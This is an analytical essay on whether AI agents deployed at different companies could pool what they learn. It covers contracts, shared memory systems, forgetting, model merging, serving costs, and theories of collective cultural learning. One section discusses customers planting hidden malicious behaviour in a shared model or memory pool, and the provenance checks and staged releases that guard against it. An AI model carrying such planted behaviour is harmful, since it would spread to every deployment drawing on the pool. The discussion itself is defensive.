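A no-training clause restricts what the provider does with customer content. If bank A trained a model on its own sessions and deliberately sent the provider the update, it would in effect be consenting, though a careful lawyer would want that consent in writing. The case is harder if the provider's software runs inside the bank's storage and calculates updates automatically. The provider could argue that it never received any content. The bank could answer that the provider had still trained a model on the bank's content, and that the contract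 doesn't specify where the computer doing the training has to be.

The bank has the better argument under both main wordings, because calculating an update is training, done only to improve the provider's services. Secure aggregation and differential privacy reduce what the provider can learn about bank A, but training still took place. A contract meant to allow this pooling should name derived updates and state whether its privacy guarantee protects a single record or the whole company.

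For the leading closed models, the question is still largely theoretical because customers don't have the weights and can't calculate an update to them. A group of banks could instead jointly train an open-weight model. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their services to build competing models, so a bank that trained an open model on transcripts of Claude's work could break its contract. Fed-SE avoids this problem because the open model learns from its own attempts.

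Zero data retention doesn't block any of these methods if the bank keeps its own logs, but privacy and competition law still apply. An update may itself count as personal data, and the RealPage settlement restricts even aggregated data, so averaging wouldn't make it safe for banks to share what they know about interest rates.

Edits to skill files raise the fewest contractual problems. Bank A owns what its agent writes, no model's weights change, and an employee can read the two sentences about the 10,000-row limit before anyone outside the bank sees them.

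## Technical limits that would remain without the legal ones

Even if every customer agreed to share and no law or contract prevented it, deployments might still learn little from one another, either because pooling doesn't work well yet or because most lessons are useless elsewhere. If either were the main reason lessons stay within each deployment, lessons should rarely spread even among people who are free to share them.

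Pooling can work, at least for common lessons, when users permit it. Cursor's users outside Privacy Mode have agreed to training, and Cursor improves their shared model every few hours using their sessions. An employer can also give permission for all its employees, but their agents often still keep separate notes. *Memory as Asset* (2026) attributes this to design, because developers usually build memory as part of an individual agent, which leaves "isolated memory silos".

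### What colleagues' agents gain from each other

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system for an organisation whose employees each have their own agent. Each agent keeps notes on how to do tasks, called experiences, and notes on what its user wants, called preferences. After a session, a language model updates the user's own experiences and replaces personal details with blanks. A second step merges the accepted changes into a pool that every agent can read.

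Each user's preferences stay in that user's own store. A shared note about ordering drinks might tell an agent to check what temperature its user likes, and the agent then looks that up in the user's preferences. For each task, the agent receives at most five experiences in total from its own notes and the pool, with those from the same website or type of task chosen first. It also receives up to ten of its user's preferences and can search for more as it works.

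Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with agents that had only their own user's notes. They used four models and three sets of tasks, all with simulated users. In Mind2Web, an agent must choose the right action at each step on recorded pages from real websites. In VitaBench 2.0, it orders deliveries, uses local shops and books travel for people whose tastes change. MemoryCode tests whether an agent writes code that follows instructions from much earlier sessions. The table gives scores out of 100, first with local memory and then with sharing.

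| Model | Web steps | Services | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.06 → 47.16 | 26.93 → 29.10 | 66.41 → 69.32 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.17 → 47.96 | 22.57 → 25.03 | 78.37 → 78.53 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.67 → 43.13 | 18.33 → 19.67 | 56.24 → 57.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.29 → 47.64 | 21.88 → 23.13 | 68.07 → 69.01 |

Sharing experience helped in all 12 comparisons. It raised success on the web tasks by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, and the gains on the other two sets were mostly smaller. Knowing the user's preferences helped far more. On the service tasks, access to its own user's preferences raised Qwen's success from about 7 to 27 per cent, while colleagues' experience added only another 2 points.

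The gain from sharing also depended on what an agent's own user had already done. Hu and colleagues kept the same web tasks and demonstrations but distributed them differently among 20 users. When no agent had its own notes about the website in its task, sharing added 4.10 points. When agents had such notes for half their tasks, sharing added 1.30 points, and when they had them for nearly all their tasks, it made no real difference (−0.13). This fits Patel's expectation of diminishing returns.

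The notes in the main web test came from human demonstrations, which favored sharing. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with an agent's own attempts, including failed ones, the score with sharing fell by 5.90 points and the score with local memory by only 1.53. The advantage of sharing shrank from 4.68 points to 0.31. In real deployments, most of the available experience would be agents' own attempts. In a separate test, agents started with no notes and kept only attempts that passed a success threshold. Sharing then raised scores by about 0.7 to 3 points, but the filter used the benchmark's answer key, which a bank doesn't have.

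Sharing more can make agents perform worse. Hu and colleagues also tried a version that let agents see other users' preferences, labelled as belonging to someone else. It scored below ShareMem in all eight comparisons and below local memory in five. In coding, Gemma scored 50.05 with this version and 56.24 with local memory. One agent ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once ordered it that way, although its own user's notes specified extra ice.

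A larger pool could also be worse. In the coding test, versions that merged and pruned the pool kept between 1 and 40 notes, while versions that only added to it kept more than 460 and scored lower. Hundreds of near-copies are of little use to an agent that can read only five notes.

Hu and colleagues did not test sharing between companies. If their results carry over, bank B would gain most from bank A's notes about software it has just started using, while a large bank with years of experience of that software would gain almost nothing. The company equivalent of a preference is an internal rule, such as who must approve a payment above £50,000. A pooled note should therefore include the step of looking up the approval limit but not the figure itself, which each bank sets. Companies differ more in their tools and procedures than colleagues do, so gains of 1 to 4 points may well be optimistic.

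### Learning without overwriting

ShareMem leaves the model's weights alone. Skills that nobody can write down would have to go into the weights, where the obstacles are greater.

A model stores all its skills in the same set of numbers. Training on a new task adjusts those numbers to improve that task, and nothing in the basic calculation protects older skills. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, describe four main families of remedy:

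- mixing old examples in with the new ones, known as replay
- restricting updates to directions that disturb old skills least
- reserving separate weights for separate tasks
- penalising changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on most.

They also report that a model forgets less when it trains on its own attempts than on examples from elsewhere, which tend to move it further from its earlier behaviour. That should favour pooling a little, since bank A's and bank B's agents run on the same model.

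Some apparent forgetting is only skin-deep. The usual measure compares a model's score on each old task at the end of training with its score just after it learned that task. If a₁ and b₁ are the early and final scores on the first task, and so on for *m* old tasks, the average change is

((b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … + (b_m − a_m)) / m

A model whose score drops from 90 to 40 on one task and from 80 to 70 on another has an average change of −30. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such a drop is a real loss. They froze the inner layers of models trained on one task after another and retrained only the output layer. Retraining closed 96 to 99 per cent of the gap to a model trained on everything at once for models trained with replay or with methods that make a model imitate its earlier self, and about three quarters of the gap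 for models trained without them.

Most of the old knowledge was therefore still in the model, but the output layer no longer used it correctly. This result comes mainly from small models that sort short texts into categories, so it may not hold for an agent's longer work. Retraining the output layer, like replay, requires examples of the old tasks. A provider that deletes its session records after 30 days would have to find those examples elsewhere.

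### Knowing which attempts succeeded

A model that forgot nothing would still need good examples to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work on simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried using a separate model to read the user's reactions. One version counted polite resignation as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on failures mislabeled this way on the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed close to runs that learned from the true outcomes. But it accepted few lessons, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of the models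 that judged their own work.

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their accepted lessons strongly tended to finish lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or account. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

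An employee of bank A who thanked an agent for a reconciliation with missing rows would mislead the judge in the same way. Pooling could help where good lessons are scarce, because a thousand customers give a larger number of clear verdicts than one, but it can't help if none of them can see that the package has dropped a row.

### Merging copies that learned apart

If each customer's copy learned separately, the provider would have to combine the results. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure how much averaging destroys. Let Δₖ be the amount by which copy *k* has changed one particular weight. Then

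mean of Δₖ² = (mean of Δₖ)² + variance of Δₖ

The left side is the total strength of the changes, and the first term on the right is the part that remains after averaging. The variance, which Lee and colleagues call interference, is the part that averaging removes. If two copies change a weight by +0.3 and −0.3, the average change is zero, but if both change it by +0.3, averaging removes nothing.

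The same formula shows why averaging weakens a rare lesson. Suppose 1,000 customers contribute, and only bank A's copy has learned about the export fault. If that lesson depends on a weight that hasn't changed in the other copies, the merged model gets a thousandth of bank A's change, and averaging removes 99.9 per cent of the lesson's strength as measured by squares. The provider could scale the average back up, but that would also magnify the noise from the other customers' updates.

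Lee and colleagues examined 22 merges across four families of models and found that seven performed far worse than the model they had started from. One combined a mathematics specialist, which averaged 61.5 on six general tests, with a programming specialist, which averaged 64.8. The merged model averaged 49.5. It scored 22 per cent on school mathematics problems, although both parents had scored above 80.

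A warning score calculated from the weights alone flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 out of 14 further merges. Their repair, which discards small averaged changes as probable noise, raised the average score of the mathematics and programming merge to 67.8.

The repair mostly returns the merged model to the original model's performance, with results within the margin of error. On a harder mathematics test, the repaired model scored 30.2, while the mathematics specialist scored 53.6. The repaired model avoided the collapse but lost much of what the specialist had learned, which is the kind of skill that pooling is meant to pass on.

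*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes a remedy in which each specialist, before merging, learns to keep its own answers on its own tasks and to match the original model's answers on the other specialists' tasks. This improved the merged models in every main test. Between companies, though, the method would seem to require each customer to have sample inputs from the others' work.

### The cost of serving separate weights

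A provider could avoid merging by giving each customer a private copy that learns. This is expensive because, by Patel's estimate, DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text. The calculation comes from a blackboard lecture that Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip company MatX, gave in an interview with Patel.

To add one token to every stream, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory and then do the multiplications. Reading takes the same time however many streams there are, while the multiplications take longer with each extra stream. Let *N* be the model's total number of weights, *A* the number it uses for any one token, *B* the number of streams, *F* the chips' calculating speed and *M* their memory speed. The two times are equal when

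N / M = B × A / F

which gives

B = (F / M) × (N / A)

Pope puts F/M at about 300 on most chips, after adjusting for the size of each number in memory. He takes N/A as 8 for DeepSeek V3, so the product of the two ratios is about 2,400.

That is a low estimate. In the same lecture, Pope says DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 700 billion weights for each token, or about one in 19, which would raise the answer to roughly 5,700. He adds that operators usually run at two or three times the threshold, and the formula leaves out the memory each conversation uses.

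Below the threshold, fewer streams share the same reading time. With a threshold of 2,400, the formula gives these costs:

| Streams sharing one set of weights | Cost per token, relative to efficient use |
|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 |
| 240 | 10 |
| 24 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,400 |

Real penalties would be smaller, because each conversation also has costs that sharing can't reduce. Pope puts the worst case at about a thousandfold, so Patel's suggested hundredfold penalty for a lone user is cautious. A large bank with thousands of agents working at once could afford private weights, but a small accountancy firm couldn't.

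*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* applies the estimate only to customers who need a full set of changed weights. A low-rank adapter is much smaller because it leaves the main weights unchanged and stores the change to each large table of weights as two thin tables, which are multiplied together. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 needs 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4 per cent as many. Many customers can share the main weights while each uses its own adapter. Kongsilp cites earlier research that found adapters learn less than full training but also forget less.

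Serving costs are therefore a bigger obstacle to private learning for each customer than to pooling, because a single model that learned from all customers would cost the same to run as today's models.

### Continual learning in late 2026

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described frozen weights as the norm for released models, and that still seems true of most leading models. Cursor's frequent updates are an exception. Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights in November, but it is a laboratory model.

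Researchers disagree about how far away a general solution is. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. Baseten (2026) considers continual learning intractable in general-purpose models and expects customers to turn to narrow, specialized models instead. Both have a commercial interest in their answer, since Sutton has just co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning and Baseten runs AI models for other companies.

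Beren Millidge, who suggested the "hive mind" model, takes a position between them. When asked in September why AI might fail to transform the world by 2036, he named unsolved continual learning as one reason but thought such a failure unlikely (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks models could learn on the job much as people do, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He says they are held back because they are worse than people at checking their own work and learn less from each experience. Kongsilp's results closely fit the first weakness, at least for small models.

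Much of the practical progress has moved outside the weights. Hou and colleagues describe a shift towards memory stores, skill files and rules of interaction that improve with use. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes, and models trained to use them, will make this modest kind of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. If so, pooling can begin before anyone solves learning in weights. A lesson as simple as bank A's workaround could already be pooled this way.

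### One bad contribution reaches everyone

A shared store also creates a security risk that separate stores avoid. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* asks how a provider that merges lessons from many users could stop some of them from planting hidden malicious behaviour in the common model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that even well-meant feedback, if there is enough of it, could make a model forget its original training, including how to behave.

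Suppose each of *n* customers has a small, independent chance *p* of contributing something harmful that passes every check. If the customers are isolated, the expected number of affected deployments is *n* × *p*. If they all draw on one pool, a single harmful contribution affects all *n*, so the expected number is

n × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If each of 1,000 customer deployments has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being corrupted, the expected number affected is 0.1 when they are isolated. If they pool what they learn and one corrupted deployment affects all the others, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are affected, which raises the expected number to about 95. Attackers would also try harder to corrupt a pool that thousands of companies use, so the chance of corruption per deployment would probably rise.

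Good lessons spread as widely as bad ones, so this risk isn't a decisive argument against pooling. But a pool needs much stricter checks than a private memory store. A provider can record where each lesson came from, test it separately, release it to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. These steps are all easier with a skill file than with a weight update. Because bad lessons can spread, a cautious security team might refuse to connect its agents to a common store even with legal approval.

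### Obstacles that better methods could remove

| Obstacle | Could better methods remove it? |
|---|---|
| New training overwrites old skills | Probably, since much of the old knowledge survives |
| Merged copies damage each other | Partly; researchers can prevent most collapses but still lose specialist skill |
| Averaging dilutes a rare lesson | Yes, if the lesson fits in a written note; unsolved in weights |
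| Private weights cost too much to serve | Largely, with adapters or one shared model |
| Agents can't tell success from failure | Partly; user reactions can't reveal what users can't see |
| A harmful lesson reaches everyone | Only reduced, because no check is perfect |
| An agent applies someone else's preferences | Largely, by keeping them out of the pool |
| The lesson is false or useless elsewhere | No |
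| The recipient already knows the lesson | No |

The last two rows describe the lessons themselves. Bank A's agent may learn that the bank's Leeds branch records refunds under an unusual code. Even if a system could share that fact with bank B instantly, it would not apply there and could only mislead bank B. Most of what agents learn may be local in this way, as Dennis and colleagues' count suggested.

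Better methods could still help separate local lessons from general ones. The 10,000-row workaround applies to anyone with the same version of the accounting package, so a note that named the version could be sent to the right agents and deleted once the maker repaired the fault. Advice like the hospital's about box 12 is harder to label, because no one can tell whether it is worth pooling until several hospitals have compared their requests, which itself requires some pooling.

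## What separation does to collective learning

When lessons stay inside each deployment, bank B's agent has to find the 10,000-row limit for itself, and the bank loses a few hours. Research on human societies suggests that separation can do more harm, because small groups without contact may improve more slowly than one large connected group and, under some conditions, may lose skills they already have. Other research has found that some separation helps, because groups that can't copy each other try different things.

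Much of this work belongs to the theory of the collective brain, which holds that a population's technology depends on how many people exchange ideas as well as on how able each person is. A bigger network contains more people who might discover something and more who can remember it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka community in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, though no single member knew all of them.

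### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that Tasmanians had a small toolkit because isolation had left them too few people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians also appear to have lost some of their earlier tools. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappeared.

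In his model, each of *N* people has some level of skill at a task such as making nets. In every round, all of them try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each round by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is the amount of skill a typical learner loses in copying, which is larger for tasks that are hard to imitate, and β is the spread of the learners' results. If learners make very different guesses, β is large, and the best of them may become much more skilled than the person they copied.

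The natural logarithm, ln *N*, appears because the best result in a bigger group tends to be further above the average, and everyone copies that result in the next round. It grows slowly, so ten times as many learners add only 2.3β. The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve Henrich chose for the results. Its longer tail on the high side pulls the average a little above the most common result.

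Suppose a million AI agents work for 1,000 customers, with 1,000 agents each, and that α is 8 and β is 1. These values are invented. If all the agents learn from one another, their average skill changes by

−8 + 0.577 + ln 1,000,000 = −8 + 0.577 + 13.816 ≈ +6.4

If each customer's agents learn only among themselves, the change is

−8 + 0.577 + ln 1,000 = −8 + 0.577 + 6.908 ≈ −0.5

The same agents therefore improve quickly when connected and slowly get worse when separated. Skill grows only if *N* is greater than

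e^(α/β − 0.577)

which is about 1,700 here. A customer with 2,000 agents would gain about 0.2 per round, while a small firm with five would lose almost 6.

### Copying without loss

Digital copying can be lossless. An agent that loads bank A's skill file receives exactly the words bank A's agent wrote. If α is zero and β is still 1, the connected million gain 14.4 per round and each isolated group gains 7.5. Separation then roughly doubles the time to reach any given level, but no group's level falls.

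Some ways of passing on experience lose skill. In Dennis and colleagues' tests, a model did far worse with a repeatedly compressed summary than with the full conversation. A lesson that agents pass on by summarising one another's summaries would have a high α, even though every step is digital. Customers can mostly avoid this by keeping the original file. An agent can then also return to the old instructions if a change makes things worse, which a Tasmanian toolmaker couldn't do once the last expert had died.

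Perfect copying causes a different problem, because learners who all match the best one stay at that level. Henrich points out that if everyone replicates a skill exactly, β is zero as well as α. The formula then gives a gain of zero for a population of any size. The gains of 14.4 and 7.5 require agents that copy exactly and then try different things.

### Why a million copies are not a million learners

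All the agents in the example run on the same weights, so a thousand of them facing the same problem will tend to produce the same few ideas and overlook the same things. Models generate words partly at random, which adds some variety, but much less than a thousand people with different upbringings would bring.

In the formula, this sameness reduces β. The table shows the change in average skill per round if shared weights cut β in half.

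| | One connected million | Each isolated group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 8, β = 1 | +6.4 | −0.5 |
| α = 8, β = 0.5 | −0.8 | −4.3 |
| α = 0, β = 1 | +14.4 | +7.5 |
| α = 0, β = 0.5 | +7.2 | +3.7 |

With β at 0.5 and lossy copying, even the million connected agents lose skill. With lossless copying they still gain, but it would take about 1.8 trillion of them to match the million more varied agents, so adding copies is a very poor substitute for variety. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), which ran simulations with the same two terms, found that the more AI reduces variation among learners, the less skill accumulates, and that the choice matters most in large populations.

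Agents on the same model can still learn different things if they do different work. Bank A's agent discovered the fault because bank A happened to export more than 10,000 rows, and any other copy of the model might have discovered it there too. The first agent at a shipping company may therefore add a lot more than a bank's thousandth reconciliation agent, which probably adds little that is new.

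Separation therefore slows learning more than the earlier figures suggest. Suppose the 1,000 agents at each customer are so alike that they count as only 10 independent learners. With α at zero and β at 1, a connected population, now equivalent to 10,000 learners, gains 9.8 per round, and an isolated customer gains 2.9. Separation now more than triples the time needed, instead of doubling it, because most of the variety is between customers.

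### Islands, tools and the critics

The best-known field evidence for Henrich's theory comes from the Pacific, where the sea limits contact between groups. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools that ten island peoples used around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying shellfish off a reef counted as one part, and a crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones.

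Ten cases is a small sample, and Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as a risky food supply. Only two supported a link with population size. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other was a study of 45 farming and herding societies by Mark Collard, one of the critics, and colleagues (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*).

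Vaesen and colleagues also objected that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and rarely seek out the best expert. In their simulations, population size had no effect when everyone learned from a parent or copied the most common behaviour. They also doubted the Tasmanian story, because bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes they kept making.

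Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that learning from parents slows the process without changing its direction. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change per round becomes

p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

which is positive or negative in exactly the same cases as before, unless *p* is zero. They cited evidence that people do learn from parents first and then update from someone more successful. They also argued that the negative studies had counted the wrong thing, because a census figure for one group leaves out the neighbours it learns from. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. The argument hasn't ended: *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, published in 2023, still calls the hypothesis "highly debated" and lists findings on both sides.

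For AI systems, the dispute about copying matters more than the history of bone points. A large population helps only if learners can tell who is doing well. Agents at a thousand banks would gain nothing from their numbers if every faulty export looked like a success. The reply about neighbours also applies. *N* is the number of learners who exchange lessons, so a provider with a million agents doesn't have a population of a million if its contracts keep their lessons apart.

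Seeing more examples can even hinder learning. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 people make paper planes over successive "generations". Planes flew further over time when each person could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, even though the larger sets included better planes. The researchers suspect that the extra examples overloaded people's memory. Even with one plane to study, people improved only about as much as others did by practising alone. Agents with limited room for notes may have a similar difficulty. In the tests of ShareMem, the biggest pools of notes scored worse than small ones.

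### When partly separate groups do better

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the effect of connection directly. They put 144 students at the University of Montpellier into groups of six to play a game about curing a virtual disease. On each of 72 turns, a player mixed three ingredients and received a score. Of the 56 possible mixtures of the six starting ingredients, two unlocked new ingredients, each of which began its own line of better and better remedies. To get beyond the third level, a player had to combine the third-level ingredients from both lines.

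In 12 of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each turn. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for 36 turns players saw only their partner's results. After that, players went one at a time to another pair for three turns and then returned to their own.

| Third-level ingredients the group discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| From line A | 50% | 91.7% |
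| From line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| From both lines | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. When one player found a useful ingredient, others usually adopted it within two turns, and the whole group followed the same line. By then, starting on the other line was less rewarding, so nobody had a reason to do it. On average, these groups made their best remedy after 35 turns and then stopped improving. In the partly connected groups, pairs often followed different lines, and visitors later brought the two lines together. All seven groups that had both third-level ingredients combined them.

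The remedy game was built to reward combining two lines of work, so it can't show how often real problems do. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better. Players in that experiment searched a map for the most valuable spot and could jump anywhere at any time, so early copying didn't trap them. Recipes in the remedy game were also easy to learn from other players, so small groups had little risk of losing skills. None of the groups consisted of pairs that never met, so the experiment didn't test complete isolation.

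In *Divide and conquer*, a later simulation, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) added the risk of loss. They divided 600 simulated learners into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Learners invented new items by improving the most complex one they knew, copied items from others in their group, and sometimes made mistakes that left them with a simpler version. In each step, a learner had a 1 per cent chance of leaving to visit another group.

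In the simulation, a parameter r also set how much variety an invention needed. To improve an item of complexity *C*, a learner had to know at least *C*^r different items. When r was 1, anyone who could make the item already knew enough. Improving an item of complexity 5 required knowing at least 8 different items when r was 1.3, and 13 when r was 1.6.

| How far invention depends on variety | Division that reached the highest complexity |
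|---|---|
| Not at all (r = 1) | One group of 600 |
| Weakly (r = 1.3) | Five groups of 120 |
| Strongly (r = 1.6) | Ten groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they kept losing their most complex items. The undivided population rarely lost anything, but when r was above 1 its members knew mostly the same things and ran out of new combinations. Raising the chance of a visit from 1 to 10 per cent had a similar effect on the ten groups, which became more alike and reached lower complexity.

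Copying mistakes sometimes helped the undivided population, since a learner who failed to acquire an item properly could end up on a new line. Agents that copy files perfectly would lack this accidental source of variety, but they would avoid most of the losses that held back the small groups, so they might do best when divided more finely than people.

The history of the board game Go offers a rough parallel outside the laboratory. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the variety of play after the Second World War was greatest when players belonged to many small communities. It declined as they joined fewer, larger ones, first through international play, then online, and then in the era of AI programs stronger than any human. Several things changed at once, so the record can't isolate the effect of connection. Less variety also doesn't mean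 worse play, since players may have abandoned bad openings.

### Experiments with AI agents

Research on networks of AI agents is much newer. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, reports that the effects of network structure in human groups reappear "with striking fidelity" among language models. Groups of agents, like groups of people, benefit from size and diversity up to a point, after which more of either makes them perform worse.

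There is still little evidence on the kind of problem that Derex and Boyd studied. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) placed groups of language-model agents on different networks and had them search a space together. It reports no known earlier study that did this. It also notes that results depend on the model version, so a finding about one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

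Other experiments suggest that connected learners also need to be selective about whom they learn from. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes simple simulated learners that try to recover hidden signals from a mixture and share their tentative solutions. When they shared right and wrong solutions indiscriminately, individual failures became group failures. When they learned more from those that had succeeded, the group could solve problems that its members had failed to solve individually. This agrees with the human research on copying the best, and with Kongsilp's finding that models decline when they train on failures they have misclassified as successes.

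*TerraLingua* (2026) studied populations of language-model agents that could create things and build on one another's creations. Some populations developed rules and institutions and kept extending earlier work, while others collapsed. Having many intelligent or creative agents didn't guarantee progress, which also depended on pressure from the environment, limits on what each agent could handle, and lasting objects that later agents could reuse. Skill files and memory stores are such objects, and most of them currently stay with one customer.

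### The network that customers and providers form

The contracts, retention limits and rivalries between firms produce a network that none of these experiments reproduced.

| Link | What passes along it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Between one customer's agents | Notes, skill files and records | Strong, if the customer sets up shared storage |
| Between customers | Published fixes, and people who change jobs | Weak |
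| From the provider to customers | A new model | Strong, and the same for everyone |
| From business customers to the provider | Feedback, and sessions from those who opt in | Weak |

In the example of a million agents split among 1,000 customers, about 500 million pairs of agents share a customer and could exchange lessons directly, which is only 0.1 per cent of all possible pairs. In the remedy game, 3 of the 15 possible pairs (20 per cent) in each partly connected group could see each other's results even before the visits began.

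Group size matters as well as the share of connected pairs, because a group of 1,000 can preserve far more than a pair of students. Large banks may therefore resemble the medium-sized groups that did well in Derex and colleagues' simulation. A small accountancy firm is closer to the groups of ten that couldn't keep what they had invented, although the firm would at least keep its files.

The larger difference is that ideas could travel both ways when a student visited another pair, whereas a provider mostly sends models out to every customer and takes in little of what business customers' agents have learned. Each release gives all the customers the same habits and blind spots, much as full connection did to the groups of six, but it doesn't bring them what other customers have discovered. In this respect, customers become alike as they would in a connected population, while still repeating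 each other's work as they would in a separated one.

That description is too bleak in some ways, because individual users' sessions reach the provider, and so does anything published on the web. Customers can also choose among several providers, and their notes and skill files still differ from one another after a new model arrives. But the lessons that reach a new model come disproportionately from people writing code or chatting in personal accounts, so they are unlikely to include a fault that appears only in a bank's month-end exports.

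### What each arrangement gains and loses

If 1,000 customers run into the row limit and each customer's agent needs three hours to diagnose it, the agents spend 3,000 hours on a problem that one of them could have diagnosed for all in three.

Lessons that most customers never discover may cost more. Suppose each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of finding a much better way to check exports. In a connected population, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

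1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

and then all 1,000 have it. If the customers are isolated, the expected number that have it at the end of the year is one.

Pooling spreads harmful lessons as widely as useful ones, and separation gives people time to notice them. Soltoggio and colleagues make this argument for AI systems that keep knowledge in many separate units. If one unit fails, the others lose little and can later restore what it knew, whereas the failure of a central model could be catastrophic. For today's customers, this protection covers only notes and skill files. A false entry in bank A's memory store can't affect bank B, but if the shared model tends to accept a success message without counting the rows, both banks have that weakness however well their contracts separate them.

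Whether separation is useful as a source of variety depends on the kind of lesson. A row limit is a fact about a piece of software, so nobody gains from having 1,000 firms investigate it independently. Once one agent has confirmed it, the others should be told. In the simulation's terms, r is 1 and a single connected group does best. Fraud, by contrast, can be detected in many ways. Early success with one method could discourage work on the rest, and the best method may combine several. If all the banks' agents adopted the first method that worked, they might never find a better one.

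But variety can also persist without separate networks. Derex and colleagues note that scientists can all read each other's work online and still pursue different lines of research, because a physicist and a biologist have different training and work on different problems. Agents for banks, hospitals and shipping companies would likewise still face different problems if they shared what they learned. Sharing would be more likely to reduce variety among agents for ten banks doing nearly identical work.

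*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that AI will become more varied. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all quite similar because they were trained on roughly the same data. If models learn from their work, he expects their different experiences to produce more distinct minds. The number of minds would depend on how providers use that experience. If each provider merged all its customers' lessons into one model, there might still be about five minds, though less alike than now. There could be thousands if each large customer kept its own learning model. That would raise β in Henrich's formula, which helps far more than adding identical copies.

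But the formula assumes that everyone can then learn from whoever did best. In the remedy game, separation helped only after the visits began, when players could combine what the pairs had found. If ten banks each developed a different method of detecting fraud and never compared them, nine would not be using the best one.
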